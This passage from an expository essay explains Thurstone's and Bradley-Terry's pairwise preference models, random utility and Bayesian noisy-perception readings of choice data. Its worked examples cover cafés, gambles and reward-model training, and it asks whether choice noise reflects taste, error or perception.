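# Random utility and noisy perception: two readings of pairwise preference models

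## Thurstone's law of comparative judgement and the models that followed

Pairwise preference models predict how often people will choose one of two options over the other. Psychologists use them to place sounds, faces or opinions on a scale, economists use them to forecast which goods or routes people will choose, and AI developers use them to turn human judgements of pairs of answers into scores for training. The models date back to 1927, when Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published his law of comparative judgement. They all give each option a score and predict that the wider the gap between two scores, the more often people will choose the higher-scoring option.

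A percentage below 100 means that someone sometimes chose the other option, and the models leave open why. That person may have preferred it, made a slip, or perceived the options poorly. Anyone who uses the scores, say to pick one policy for a whole population, has to care which explanation is right, because overruling a person's mistake is very different from overruling their wish.

### One stimulus, many impressions

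In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights, greys or handwriting samples on several occasions does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the inner response to a stimulus fluctuates. He called this response the "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. A stimulus's most common response fixes its place on the scale. The standard deviation of its responses is its "discriminal dispersion", which is large for an ambiguous handwriting sample. In this model, an observer compares A with B by drawing one response from each distribution and reporting the stimulus whose response is higher.

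Both distributions are normal, which Thurstone presented more as a definition than an assumption. Nobody can measure the psychological scale independently, so he defined its spacing as whatever makes the responses to a stimulus normally distributed. The definition can still be tested, because the same spacing has to work for neighbouring stimuli too. He suggested that others try different distributions, such as the triangular, to see whether the predictions improved.

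In its complete form the law reads:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the two dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the draws. x₁₂ is the observed proportion of choices converted to standard deviations, so it is 0 for an even split and about 0.71 for 76%. r can be positive because a judge in a generous mood marks both samples up, or negative because an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse.

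With a separate r for every pair there are more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone set out five cases. Case I concerns one observer who judges every pair many times, with r constant throughout, and it needs at least five stimuli before the equations have a solution. Case II applies the same equation to a group whose members each judge every pair once. Case III adds the assumption that r is zero, Case IV that the dispersions are nearly equal, and Case V that they are exactly equal. Thurstone thought Case V fit for rather coarse scaling and warned against assuming it without an experimental test. It is nonetheless the version that most people now mean by Thurstone's model (statisticians also call it probit). In modern notation, with μ for an option's mean value and σ for the common dispersion:

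P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 appears because the variances of the two noisy draws add, so their difference has variance 2σ². If A's mean lies one σ above B's, the gap is 1/√2, or about 0.71, standard deviations of the difference. Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so A wins about 76% of the time. Equal means would give 50%, and a gap of two σ would give about 92%.

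### What the 76% could be

If A is chosen over B in 76 of 100 choices, there are at least three possible explanations. One person with changeable tastes could have made all 100 choices, wanting A more on 76 occasions and B more on the other 24. A hundred people with fixed tastes could have made one choice each, with 76 preferring A and 24 preferring B. Or A could suit all hundred people better, by the same amount, but because they perceive the options imprecisely, B looked better to 24 of them.

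The choice frequency (the share of occasions, or of people, on which one option wins) is the same in all three examples, and Case V fits each with a gap of one σ. The person whose preferences changed never made a mistake, and neither did anyone in the crowd whose preferences differed. Among the people who perceived the options unclearly, 24 chose the worse one and would have welcomed a second look.

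The changeable person and the divided crowd both fit the *random-taste reading*, in which the randomness is a real difference in what people want, either between people or between one person's occasions. The people who saw dimly fit the *noisy-perception reading*. Their utility (how much an option is really worth to the chooser) is fixed, but they see the options through noise and pick what looks best given the resulting belief. In the *decision-error reading*, utility is fixed and the chooser knows it, but she slips in comparing the options or in responding. A shopper who knows she prefers the dark roast but takes the wrong packet off the shelf has made a decision error. If she read a smudged label and sensibly concluded that the other packet was the dark roast, the noise was in her perception. Perceptual noise enters before she has settled what each packet is worth to her, and decision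 noise enters afterwards.

Strzalecki (2025) notes in *Random Utility* that choices vary both in psychologists' experiments on perception and in economists' experiments on choice. They may also vary because people fail to notice some of the options or randomise on purpose.

The noisy-perception reading uses "belief" in the Bayesian sense. Suppose a man has to say which of two parcels is heavier. Before he touches either, he expects a parcel of that size to weigh about 2 kg. This expectation is his *prior*. He lifts one and it feels like 3 kg. That impression is a *signal*, and he knows it is imprecise. His *posterior*, what he believes after the lift, is a compromise between the two that favours the more reliable one. If he trusts them equally, he ends up at 2.5 kg; if his arm is tired, he stays closer to 2 kg. He then names the parcel with the higher posterior. When he has the same prior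 for both parcels and senses their weights equally imprecisely, he believes that the one that felt heavier is heavier, so Thurstone's rule can follow from Bayes' rule. If he had reason to expect one of them to be full of books, the parcel he believes is heavier could differ from the one that felt heavier.

### From weights to wants

The noisy-perception reading is close to obvious for lifted weights. The cylinders have a true order that a balance can establish, so an observer who gets it wrong has made an error. Thurstone soon moved on from weights. Looking back in the 1950s, he recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that when he taught the classical methods, it was more interesting to ask students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. His equation applied directly to these questions because it needed no physical measurements.

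Thurstone published his study of offences, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, in the same year as the law. He had 266 Chicago students consider all 171 pairings of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and underline the worse one in each pair. Forgery seemed worse than bootlegging to 75.4% of the students, which under Case V puts the two just under one σ apart, almost exactly as in the running example. Thurstone used the fitted scale values and dispersions to predict that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. The model fitted decently overall, though other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9.

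Thurstone's design does not settle why a quarter of the students thought bootlegging worse than forgery. He still used the language of experiments on judging weights, giving each offence a "standard error of observation", as though it had a true seriousness that the students perceived imperfectly. But he also made clear that he was measuring seriousness as judged, whatever the objective consequences, so there was no independent measure to check the judgements against. This was the middle of Prohibition, and students may simply have disagreed about alcohol. Some students in the preliminary trials had not known what certain offences were, and the brief definitions that Thurstone then handed out may not have fully solved the problem. The instructions also told anyone who found two offences equally serious to underline one anyway, "even if you have to make a sort of guess".

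Thurstone saw part of the difficulty. He had derived the method for one person who judges the whole list many times, but he applied it to 266 people who each judged it once, a step he called "a weak point in the argument". The original law came with a similar caution that the group version is safe if the group "is not split in some curious way". He later wrote that one can hardly expect a population's liking for oysters to follow a bell curve, so his newer scaling method assumed normal error only within a person who repeats a judgement. Whether the population's tastes were normal, skewed or two-peaked became an empirical question. This method separates variation within a person from disagreement between people, but it does not address whether a person's judgements vary because their tastes change or because their perception is noisy.

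Economists came to the same mathematics from a different problem. Their textbook consumer has settled preferences and picks the best option available, so choices that looked random were hard to explain. *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of early attempts to deal with this problem, credits Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen with pioneering a definition of probabilistic preference in 1936. The decisive step came in 1960, when Jacob Marschak, partly in joint work with H. D. Block, introduced economists to the results of Thurstone and of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

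Daniel McFadden, who turned the theory into a working forecasting tool, explained why it appealed to economists. He wrote in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that a single subject who draws a new utility function for each choice and then maximises it is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utilities, where an experimenter samples people at random and observes one choice from each. In the population reading, nobody behaves irrationally or even inconsistently, and the randomness comes from not knowing who was sampled. In a recollection published in Access Magazine, McFadden said he pictured a distribution of tastes with a tipping point. Changing the cost of an option moves the tipping point and so changes the share of people who switch.

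By this stage the discriminal process had become a utility, and the approach was called "random utility". McFadden still wrote of choosing the noise distribution to reflect variation in "tastes and perceptions" across the population. But the algebra puts both into a single random term added to an option's mean utility, and everything in that term counts towards the utility that the person maximises. A misjudged product therefore counts as a preference, whereas in 1927 a misjudged weight, modelled by the same equation with different labels, counted as an error.

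### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a near twin of Thurstone's model (the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at it independently in 1929). Give A and B the scores sA and sB. Then:

P(A over B) = e^sA / (e^sA + e^sB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores, μA − μB. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the probability of preferring A as F(μA − μB) in both Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry, where F is the normal cumulative distribution function in the first and the logistic in the second.

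The logistic curve can also be derived from a Thurstone-style model. Suppose each option's value on a given occasion is its score plus independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. If A's value is t, the probability that B's is lower is exp(−e^(sB − t)). Multiplying this by the density of A's value at t and integrating over all t gives e^sA / (e^sA + e^sB), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The result is due to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. It also holds for choices among more than two options, where it gives the rule that Luce derived in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, without assuming any inner process.

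Thurstone's model, which uses normal noise, and the Bradley-Terry model, which uses Gumbel noise, make almost the same predictions for pairs. If the Bradley-Terry scores are scaled so that the two models agree at 76%, which takes a score difference of about 1.15, then both predict 64% at half that difference. At twice that difference, Thurstone's model predicts 92% and Bradley-Terry predicts 91%. When the scale is chosen for the best overall match, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point, and it would take thousands of choices on each pair to tell them apart.

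Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that noise distributions other than the Gumbel also yield Bradley-Terry on pairs. These are ruled out only when people also choose among three options at a time. Yellott also gave a possible reason to favour the Gumbel. Someone choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be just as likely to take coffee when offered ten identical servings of each and still allowed only one. Among models in which every option gets independent noise of the same form, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. This argument is about what choice probabilities should look like. Neither it nor a good fit of the Bradley-Terry model to pairwise choices is evidence of whether the noise is taste, slip or blur.

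### What the scores measure

Only differences between scores enter either formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and analysts have to fix the zero point by convention. Cattelan analyses the choices of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics among six foreign universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm, the least popular, set to 0, London scores 0.98 and Paris 0.56. The gap of 0.42 implies that 66% would choose London over Paris (the unit here is the standard deviation of the difference, so no √2 appears). The scores don't show whether the students would enjoy any of the six, because someone who likes every option and someone who dislikes them all can make identical choices.

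The unit is arbitrary in a more troublesome way. Thurstone's formula contains the gap only as a ratio to σ, so a gap of 1 with noise of 1 and a gap of 10 with noise of 10 both give 76%. The data therefore identify only the difference in value measured in units of the noise. A modest score difference can mean either that the options are nearly equally good or that one is much better and the choosers were very noisy.

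A reward model is a neural network that learns scores of this kind for text. A developer shows annotators a prompt with two responses from a language model, and each annotator (a person, or another model standing in for one) marks the better response. The network takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small on average over all the comparisons:

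loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to about 0.27 if the chosen response is ahead by 1.15, and rises to about 1.43 if it is behind by that much. If annotators compare the same two responses many times and 76% choose A, the average loss on that pair is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by 1.15, the log-odds of 76%. The 24% who chose B affect the result only by reducing the gap to 1.15, and the reduction is the same whether they wanted B or misread A. The network can also score responses that no annotator saw, and the developer uses those scores to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

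## Random utility: changing tastes, different people, or plain error

Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model are both random utility models. In such a model, the chooser's values for all the options are drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't depend on which options are on the menu, and she picks the one on the menu that she values most. The definition doesn't require a particular noise curve, and it covers menus of any size.

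### Three ways to write the same model

Suppose a café sells coffee, tea and juice. A customer can rank the three drinks in six ways, and a random utility model gives each ranking a probability. The shares below come from a three-option example by Im (2024), in *"Stochastic Choice Theory" by Tomasz Strzalecki*, with the letters changed to drinks.

| Ranking, best first | Share | Choice from coffee and tea | Choice from all three |
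|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, tea, juice | 10% | coffee | coffee |
| coffee, juice, tea | 10% | coffee | coffee |
| tea, coffee, juice | 10% | tea | tea |
| tea, juice, coffee | 10% | tea | tea |
| juice, coffee, tea | 10% | coffee | juice |
| juice, tea, coffee | 50% | tea | juice |

To get a choice frequency, add up the shares of the rankings that put the drink above everything else on the menu. Coffee gets 30% against tea alone. When all three drinks are available, coffee gets 20%, tea 20% and juice 60%. In symbols, for an option x and a menu A:

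P(x from A) = μ(rankings in which x is the best option in A)

Here μ is the probability distribution over rankings. We can also write the same model as a distribution over utility functions. To do this, we replace each ranking with numbers in the same order, say 3 for the favourite, 2 for the next and 1 for the last, and give each resulting utility function the probability of its ranking. A third form is a random utility function U(x, s), where s is a random state, such as which customer has walked in or what mood she is in. Each state fixes a number for every drink, so the probabilities of the states give a distribution over utility functions. Keeping only the order of the numbers gives back the rankings. As long as the number of options is finite and ties have probability zero, all three forms yield the same choice frequencies.

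The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would have worked as well as 3, 2 and 1, so the model in its general form does not represent how much anyone prefers one drink to another.

Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that with up to three options, the choice frequencies from all the menus always determine the share of customers with each ranking. For example, tea gets 30% against juice alone but only 20% when coffee is also on the menu. The 10% who switch are the customers who rank coffee first, tea second and juice last.

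### Why the menu must not change the distribution

Observed choices can contradict the model because it keeps the shares in the table fixed whichever drinks the café has in stock. Suppose coffee got 30% of choices against tea alone, and 50% after the café added juice. No set of six shares can produce those figures, because every ranking that puts coffee first of three also puts it above tea.

If the distribution of rankings could change with the menu, the figures would be easy to fit. We could suppose that 30% of customers rank coffee first when the menu has two drinks and 50% do when it has three. Any data can be fitted this way, by taking the share of people who chose each option from a menu and assigning that share to a ranking with that option on top. But a planner couldn't use such a model to forecast demand for a new train line from today's bus and car trips, because the new menu could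 have a different distribution.

Menu invariance is an assumption about people, and it can be false. A customer who sees fresh juice on the menu might conclude that the café takes care over its coffee too. People sometimes choose an option more often after another is added to the menu, which violates regularity. Choices from a single pair can't violate it, because some random utility model fits any split between coffee and tea.

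### What the noise term stands for

Economists usually write random utility in an additive form:

U(x) = v(x) + ε(x)

v(x) is a fixed number for each option and ε(x) is the random part. In the café, with the 3-2-1 scoring, juice has an average of 2.4, tea 2.0 and coffee 1.6. Take these averages as v. A customer in the largest group gives juice a 3, so her ε for juice is +0.6. Her ε for tea is 0 and for coffee −0.6. Anyone can split a random utility model like this, so the additive form has no content of its own until the analyst restricts ε, for example by assuming that it is independent across options and has the same distribution for each.

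Most econometricians treat ε as tastes, or reasons for choosing, that they cannot observe. A transport planner who knows the fares and travel times does not know that one commuter has a bad knee and another likes to read on the train. Im calls ε "private information of the agent", so the chooser knows it and only the analyst treats it as random. Charles Manski set out this view in 1977 and traced the randomness to the researcher's ignorance, including unobserved attributes of the options and the people, and flawed measurements. McFadden's version was partly a reply to an older practice. He recalled in his Nobel lecture (McFadden 2000) that economists used to model one representative consumer and attribute any deviation to errors in the data, when it might have come from unobserved factors within or across people.

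Researchers who study gambles more often take the decision-error reading. In one tradition, named after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, noise affects the comparison of two utilities, so mistakes are common when the options are nearly equal and rare when one is far better. Another tradition borrows the "trembling hand" from game theory. The chooser has a small fixed probability of taking the wrong option, however bad it is, as when a shopper picks up the wrong packet of coffee.

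The Fechner version can use the same equation as McFadden's, including the logistic curve. The equation then often multiplies v by a precision parameter, λ, so a larger λ means less noise. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) note in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that researchers typically interpret λ as a measure of rationality. On the random-taste reading, a low λ would mean only that people want different things for reasons the analyst has not recorded.

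Whether v is "the" utility depends on which interpretation is right. If ε is error, v measures what the person wants, and an option with a lower v is worse for her even when she picks it. If ε is taste, v is an average over people or over one person's moods, and it may not describe anyone. In that case, a customer who wants tea today is not making a mistake by choosing it, even if juice has the higher average.

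We cannot even tell from choices which option has the higher average utility. Suppose the 20% of customers who rank coffee first have a utility of 10 for it instead of 3. Everyone would make the same choices, so juice would still beat coffee 70 to 30, but coffee's average utility would rise from 1.6 to 3.0, above juice's 2.4. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that pair would still give juice the higher score, because it assumes that the noise has the same shape for both drinks and so cannot represent a minority with an intense taste for one of them. On the random-taste reading, v is the average utility only if that assumption about the noise is true.

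### Noise in the taste or noise in the evaluation

An analyst can assign any number to any drink, which makes the two interpretations hard to tell apart. They are easier to distinguish with gambles, because there is a theory of how the values of different gambles are related. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, showed that adding randomness to the same theory in different ways can lead to very different predictions. Two papers published shortly before had used rather different models of error, and Loomes and Sugden developed a third approach, in which the preferences themselves are random.

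A case from Apesteguia and Ballester, whose paper appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 2018, makes the difference concrete. One option is a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, which is $6.90 on average. The other is $5 for certain. The chooser follows expected utility: she converts each payoff into a utility, weights it by its probability and adds up. The utility of m dollars is

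u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1−ω)

where ω measures her aversion to risk (at ω = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of m). At ω = 0 only the average payoff matters to her, so she takes the gamble. At ω of about 0.19 she is indifferent, and above that she prefers the sure $5.

Randomness can enter through the risk attitude ω or through the expected utilities. If the risk attitude varies, each choice has its own ω, scattered around a typical value, and the chooser takes the gamble whenever ω is below 0.19. If the noise is additive, ω is fixed, and each option's expected utility gets an independent random term before the chooser compares them. The table compares both cases for the same two options, using the logistic curve with a precision of 1 for the additive noise and 2.5 for the varying attitude.

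| Typical ω | Sure sum she values as much as the gamble | Chance of gambling, additive noise | Chance of gambling, varying risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 61% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% | 31% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% | 1% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% | under 0.01% |

If the randomness comes from a varying risk attitude, more risk-averse people always gamble less. With additive noise, the chance of gambling falls as risk aversion ω rises to about 0.75, then climbs back towards 50%. A person with ω = 5 would accept $1.03 in place of the gamble, yet the additive model predicts that she will choose the gamble over $5 almost half the time.

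The reversal happens because differences in utility shrink as risk aversion rises, while the noise stays the same size. The difference in utility between $1 and $5 is 4 at ω = 0 and about 0.25 at ω = 5. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by 100 would not change which gambles she prefers, so the size of these differences is a convention. But once the model adds noise of a fixed size, that convention affects how often it predicts she will choose each gamble. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same reversal occurs, at some level of risk aversion, for every pair in which one gamble is riskier and neither is better at all levels of risk aversion. Their result holds for any continuous noise distribution, provided the noise is independent and identically distributed across the two options.

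Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, had already found a form of this problem and proposed a repair called contextual utility, which measures utilities relative to the best and worst available payoffs. In the example, $1 would always count as 0 and $60 as 1. The gamble is then worth 0.1 to everyone, while the value of the sure $5 rises from 0.07 at ω = 0 to almost 1 at ω = 5, so the reversal disappears. The repair gives up menu invariance, because the amount of noise now depends on which gambles are on offer. Apesteguia and Ballester add that it fails when a pair of gambles involves more than three possible outcomes.

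Letting only the risk attitude vary has its own weakness, because it can't explain why people in experiments sometimes choose a plainly worse option. In a Danish experiment by Andersen and colleagues, which Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed, some of the choices were between 3,850 kroner for certain and 2,000 kroner for certain. No attitude to risk favours the smaller sum, so the model predicts that nobody will ever take it. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a tremble, a chance of plain error that they estimate at about 5%, and put the rest of the variation down to taste.

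Where the noise goes also affects what researchers conclude about people. From the 7,928 choices by 253 adults in the Danish data, Apesteguia and Ballester estimate a typical ω of 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with a varying risk attitude. At these estimates, a coin flip between 3,850 and 100 kroner is worth about 1,060 and 930 kroner respectively. For the fifth of subjects most averse to risk, the estimates are further apart, at 1.47 and 1.87. Apesteguia and Ballester regard the lower, additive-noise estimates as biased. The reversal is a good reason to distrust the additive model for very cautious people, but a gap between two estimates cannot by itself show which is closer to the truth. When they estimated impatience from choices between earlier and later payments, the two methods nearly agreed (yearly discount rates of 0.27 and 0.26), as their theory predicted for such payments.

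In *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, Wilcox (2008) compared five models of noise and suggested that picking the right one may matter far more for predicting choices than settling the long-running dispute between expected utility and a rival theory in which people distort probabilities.

A varying ω need not mean changing tastes, though. Apesteguia and Ballester themselves describe the variation as a random error that distorts the preference parameter. A woman whose risk tolerance is fixed, but who misjudges it slightly at each decision, would make the same choices as one whose tolerance actually varies. The gambles show that where noise enters has testable consequences, but they don't show whether she would stand by her choice.

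### Asking the same person twice

The other distinction, between variation within a person and variation between people, is easier to test. We can ask the same question again of the hundred people, 76 of whom chose A over B. If their tastes are fixed but differ from person to person, the same 76 will choose A again. If they are all alike and each chooses A with probability 0.76, independently each time, about 36% (2 × 0.76 × 0.24) will change their answer.

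Most groups will be somewhere in between. Let p be one person's probability of choosing A, which may differ from person to person. If the two answers are independent given p, the expected share of people who switch is the average of 2p(1−p). The total variation in single choices then splits into two parts:

0.76 × 0.24 = average of p(1−p) + variance of p across people

The left side is about 0.18. If 18 of the 100 people switch, the average of p(1−p) is 0.09, so about half of the variation is within people and half is between them. Memory can bias this estimate, because someone who recalls her first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes her choices look more stable than they are.

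Several choices from each person also show which tastes go together. Suppose the café adds milk, and half its customers rank the drinks coffee, tea, milk, juice while the other half rank them tea, coffee, juice, milk. In a second café, half rank them coffee, tea, juice, milk and half tea, coffee, milk, juice. Every menu produces the same choice frequencies in both cafés, so an analyst who sees one choice per customer can't tell them apart. Asking each customer two questions would be enough if tastes don't change between the questions. People who choose coffee over tea also choose milk over juice in the first café, but juice over milk in the second.

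People often change their answers when experimenters repeat a question, so fixed differences between people cannot be the whole explanation. But a changed answer alone does not show which of the three readings is right. A consistent answer does not prove a stable taste either, since a student in Thurstone's study of offences who misunderstood the name of a crime would have misjudged it the same way every time he was asked.

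## Noisy perception: Thurstone's rule derived from Bayes' rule

On the noisy-perception reading, a chooser can choose with exactly the frequencies Thurstone's formula gives if she expects the same of both options and sees them equally well. If either condition fails, the formula may still fit her choices on a pair, but the fitted score no longer measures how much better one option is than the other.

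### From a signal to a belief

Let γ be an option's true value to the chooser. Before she examines it, she believes that γ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ0 and variance σ0². This is her prior. She then receives a signal m, the true value plus normal noise with mean zero and variance σε²:

m = γ + noise

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each possible value is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting this signal if that value were true. Both are bell curves, so multiplying them means adding their exponents:

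−(γ − μ0)² / 2σ0² − (m − γ)² / 2σε²

The sum is quadratic in γ, which makes the posterior a bell curve too. It peaks where (γ − μ0)/σ0² equals (m − γ)/σε². Solving for γ gives the posterior mean:

w·m + (1 − w)·μ0, where w = σ0² / (σ0² + σε²)

For the man who expected a 2 kg parcel and felt 3 kg, w was ½, so his estimate was 2.5 kg. If a tired arm made the noise variance three times the prior variance, w would be ¼ and his estimate would be 2.25 kg.

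The posterior mean always lies between the signal and the prior mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. Repetition does not remove it. If the man lifts a 3 kg parcel on many separate days, forgetting each time, the noise in his signals averages out, but his average belief is μ0 + w(γ − μ0), which is still 2.5 kg. Woodford (2025), in *Lecture 2* of a course on cognitive imprecision, stresses that the best possible inference from noisy evidence generally produces estimates that are wrong on average for any given object. The estimates are best in the sense that they minimize the average squared error across all the parcels the man expects to meet, which here is half what it would be if he reported each raw signal.

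### Why the prior cancels

Now give the chooser two options, with the same prior for both and independent noise of the same variance. She picks A if

w·mA + (1 − w)·μ0 > w·mB + (1 − w)·μ0

The μ0 terms are the same on both sides and drop out. Dividing by w, which is positive, leaves mA > mB. She therefore picks the option with the higher signal, just like Thurstone's observer. The difference between the signals is normal with mean γA − γB and variance 2σε², so

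P(A over B) = Φ((γA − γB) / (σε√2))

This is Case V, with true values as the scale values and perceptual noise as the dispersion. If A is worth one σε more than B, she picks A 76% of the time. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (Strzalecki, 2025) includes this derivation.

Shrinkage doesn't affect the comparison because it reduces the gap between her beliefs and their scatter by the same factor. With w at ½, her beliefs about A and B are on average half as far apart as the true values, but they also vary half as much as her signals do from one occasion to the next. If one person expects such parcels to weigh 2 kg and another expects 20 kg, they will still name the same parcel as heavier when they receive the same signals, although their guesses of the weights will differ.

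The result doesn't depend on every detail of the normal model. Woodford (2019), in *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice*, gives a more general condition for judging which of two magnitudes is greater. Picking the higher signal is optimal as long as the prior is symmetric, so that any pair of values is equally likely in either order. For example, the chooser may think that two parcels from the same sender are probably both heavy, as long as she has no reason to expect one in particular to be heavier.

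Thurstone's formula is compatible with choice based on beliefs but does not imply it, because the other two readings can lead to the same formula.

### An expectation that looks like a preference

Suppose a shopper would get the same value from two brands of coffee, A and B, but A has the better reputation, so she expects it to be one unit better before she tries a sample of each. If σ0 and σε both equal 1, then w is ½, and her belief about each brand lies halfway between what she tasted and what she expected. On average, she believes A is better by half a unit. Each belief has a standard deviation of ½ from one tasting to another, so the difference has a standard deviation of ½ × √2, or about 0.71. Dividing 0.5 by this standard deviation also gives about 0.71, so she chooses A with probability Φ(0.71), or about 76%.

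An analyst who fitted Thurstone's model to her choices would conclude that A is better by one standard deviation of the noise. In fact the brands are equally good and the whole gap comes from her prior. With prior means μA and μB, and with the same σ0 and σε for both options, the general formula is:

P(A over B) = Φ( [ (γA − γB) + (σε²/σ0²)(μA − μB) ] / (σε√2) )

The fitted gap is the difference in value plus a multiple of the difference in expectations. If B were in fact better by one unit, the two parts would cancel and she would choose each brand half the time. No number of further choices between these brands under the same conditions would separate the two parts.

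They do respond differently to noise. The table keeps σ0 at 1 and varies the noise.

| Standard deviation of noise | A is one unit better, same expectations | Equal value, A expected to be one unit better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | picks A 92% | picks A 64% |
| 1 | picks A 76% | picks A 76% |
| 2 | picks A 64% | picks A 92% |

In the middle column, the choices move towards 50% as noise grows, because noise obscures a real difference. In the last column, more noise makes the shopper rely more on reputation, so her choices become more consistent. This consistency would be a sign that she has learned very little about the coffee, though many economists treat consistent choices as a sign that the chooser knows what is good for her.

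Relying on reputation is a good policy for her if brands with A's reputation really are one unit better on average, even though it doesn't help her with this pair.

### When the better option is harder to see

Beliefs also fail to cancel when the chooser has the same prior for both options but sees one less clearly. Let both priors have mean 0 and variance 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 1 |
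| Noise variance | 3 | 1/3 |
| Weight on the signal, w | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average belief about the value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Variance of that belief across occasions | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Someone who took the signals at face value would pick A with probability Φ(1/1.83), or 71% of the time, because A's signal is higher by 1 on average and the difference between the signals has variance 3⅓ (standard deviation 1.83). The Bayesian picks A with probability Φ(−0.25/0.61), or only 34% of the time, because on average she believes A is worth 0.25 less than B, and the difference between her beliefs has standard deviation 0.61. A Thurstone model fitted to her choices would rank B above A, although A is worth twice as much to her.

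The Bayesian does worse on this pair because A happens to be unusually good. When the noise is this heavy, an option that looks worth 2 is worth only about 0.5 on average. Over many pairs with true values drawn from the prior and the same two levels of noise, she picks the better option 75% of the time, against 71% for someone who trusts the signals. If A were worth −2 and the other option −1, shrinkage would favour A, the obscure option, and she would pick it 66% of the time even though it is worse.

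Nine independent looks at A would cut its noise variance from 3 to ⅓, the same as B's. The prior would cancel again, and she would pick A 89% of the time even though her tastes had not changed.

Something like this happens when people compare two objects seen one after the other. According to Woodford, they overestimate the relative size of the first object when both are small, and underestimate it when both are large. Ashourian and Loewenstein suggested in 2011 that people recall the first object less precisely because they hold it in memory for longer, and that this imprecision pulls their estimate of it further towards the average.

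### Early noise and late noise

In both cases, the noise affected the shopper's information before she worked out what each option was worth. In *Lecture 1* of the same course, Woodford (2025) calls this early noise, as opposed to the late noise of the decision-error reading.

"Early" noise can arise outside the eyes and ears. Woodford points out that much of the relevant noise arises when people store quantities and later retrieve them for a further judgement. This matters for choices about money, because people read "$10" without trouble but, Woodford argues, still represent the size of a written number imprecisely. In a 1990 experiment, Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler showed people two-digit numbers and asked them to press a key as fast as possible to report whether each was above or below 65. People were slower and made more errors the closer the number was to 65. They were slower for 59 than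 for 51, although the first digit settles the answer in both cases, so they seem to have been comparing rough magnitudes.

Early and late noise can give identical choice frequencies for a single pair of options, but the frequencies differ when a decision combines several quantities. In 1951 Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people gambles for small change. One man could pay 5 cents for an even chance of winning X cents or nothing. The gamble is fair when X is 10, and a person who cared only about average winnings and had symmetric late noise would accept it half the time. This man accepted half the time only when X was about 10.7.

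Woodford explains the extra 0.7 cents by early noise. Suppose the man perceives each amount on a logarithmic scale, where the noise has standard deviation ν and his prior has standard deviation σ. To maximise his average winnings, he should accept if his estimate of the prize is more than twice his estimate of the price. He shrinks both estimates towards the same prior mean by the same proportion on the logarithmic scale. If he only had to name the larger amount, the shrinkage would cancel, as it did with the parcels. But he has to judge whether one amount is more than double the other, and shrinkage makes the ratio look smaller than it is. He will be indifferent when

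X / 5 = 2^(1 + ν²/σ²)

Woodford's fitted values are ν = 0.07 and σ = 0.26. With these rounded values, the indifference point is about 10.5 cents, and the man would accept the fair gamble only 31% of the time.

This explanation is attractive because the same ν accounts for both how random his choices are and how cautious they look. The fitted σ also suits the range of prizes he was offered. A standard explanation of caution, that each extra cent is worth less than the one before, is awkward here because if his utility curved as sharply at every level of wealth as this explanation requires, he would usually refuse an even chance of winning $1 trillion or losing $1. Many behavioural economists instead think that people consider each gamble in isolation and dislike losses more than they like gains. One man's choices at one price can't rule that out. But loss aversion does not by itself predict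 that people whose choices are more random will also look more cautious, as Khaw and colleagues later found they do.

Early noise also implies that making the options harder to judge will change people's average valuations as well as their consistency. Experimenters have tested this prediction with time pressure and more complicated gambles.

### Hearing a tone in static

Psychologists had to separate perception from expectation well before economists took an interest. Signal detection theory grew out of efforts to measure how accurately people operated radar equipment. Woodford reviews a classic experiment that Green and Swets reported in 1966. In each trial, a listener heard either static alone or static with a tone, and had to say which. The experimenters kept the two sounds the same but varied how often the tone was present, from 10% of trials in some blocks to 90% in others.

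They recorded the hit rate (how often she reported a tone when there was one) and the false-alarm rate (how often she reported one when there was only static). Both rates rose as the tone became more common. If her perception depended only on the sound, they should have stayed the same from block to block.

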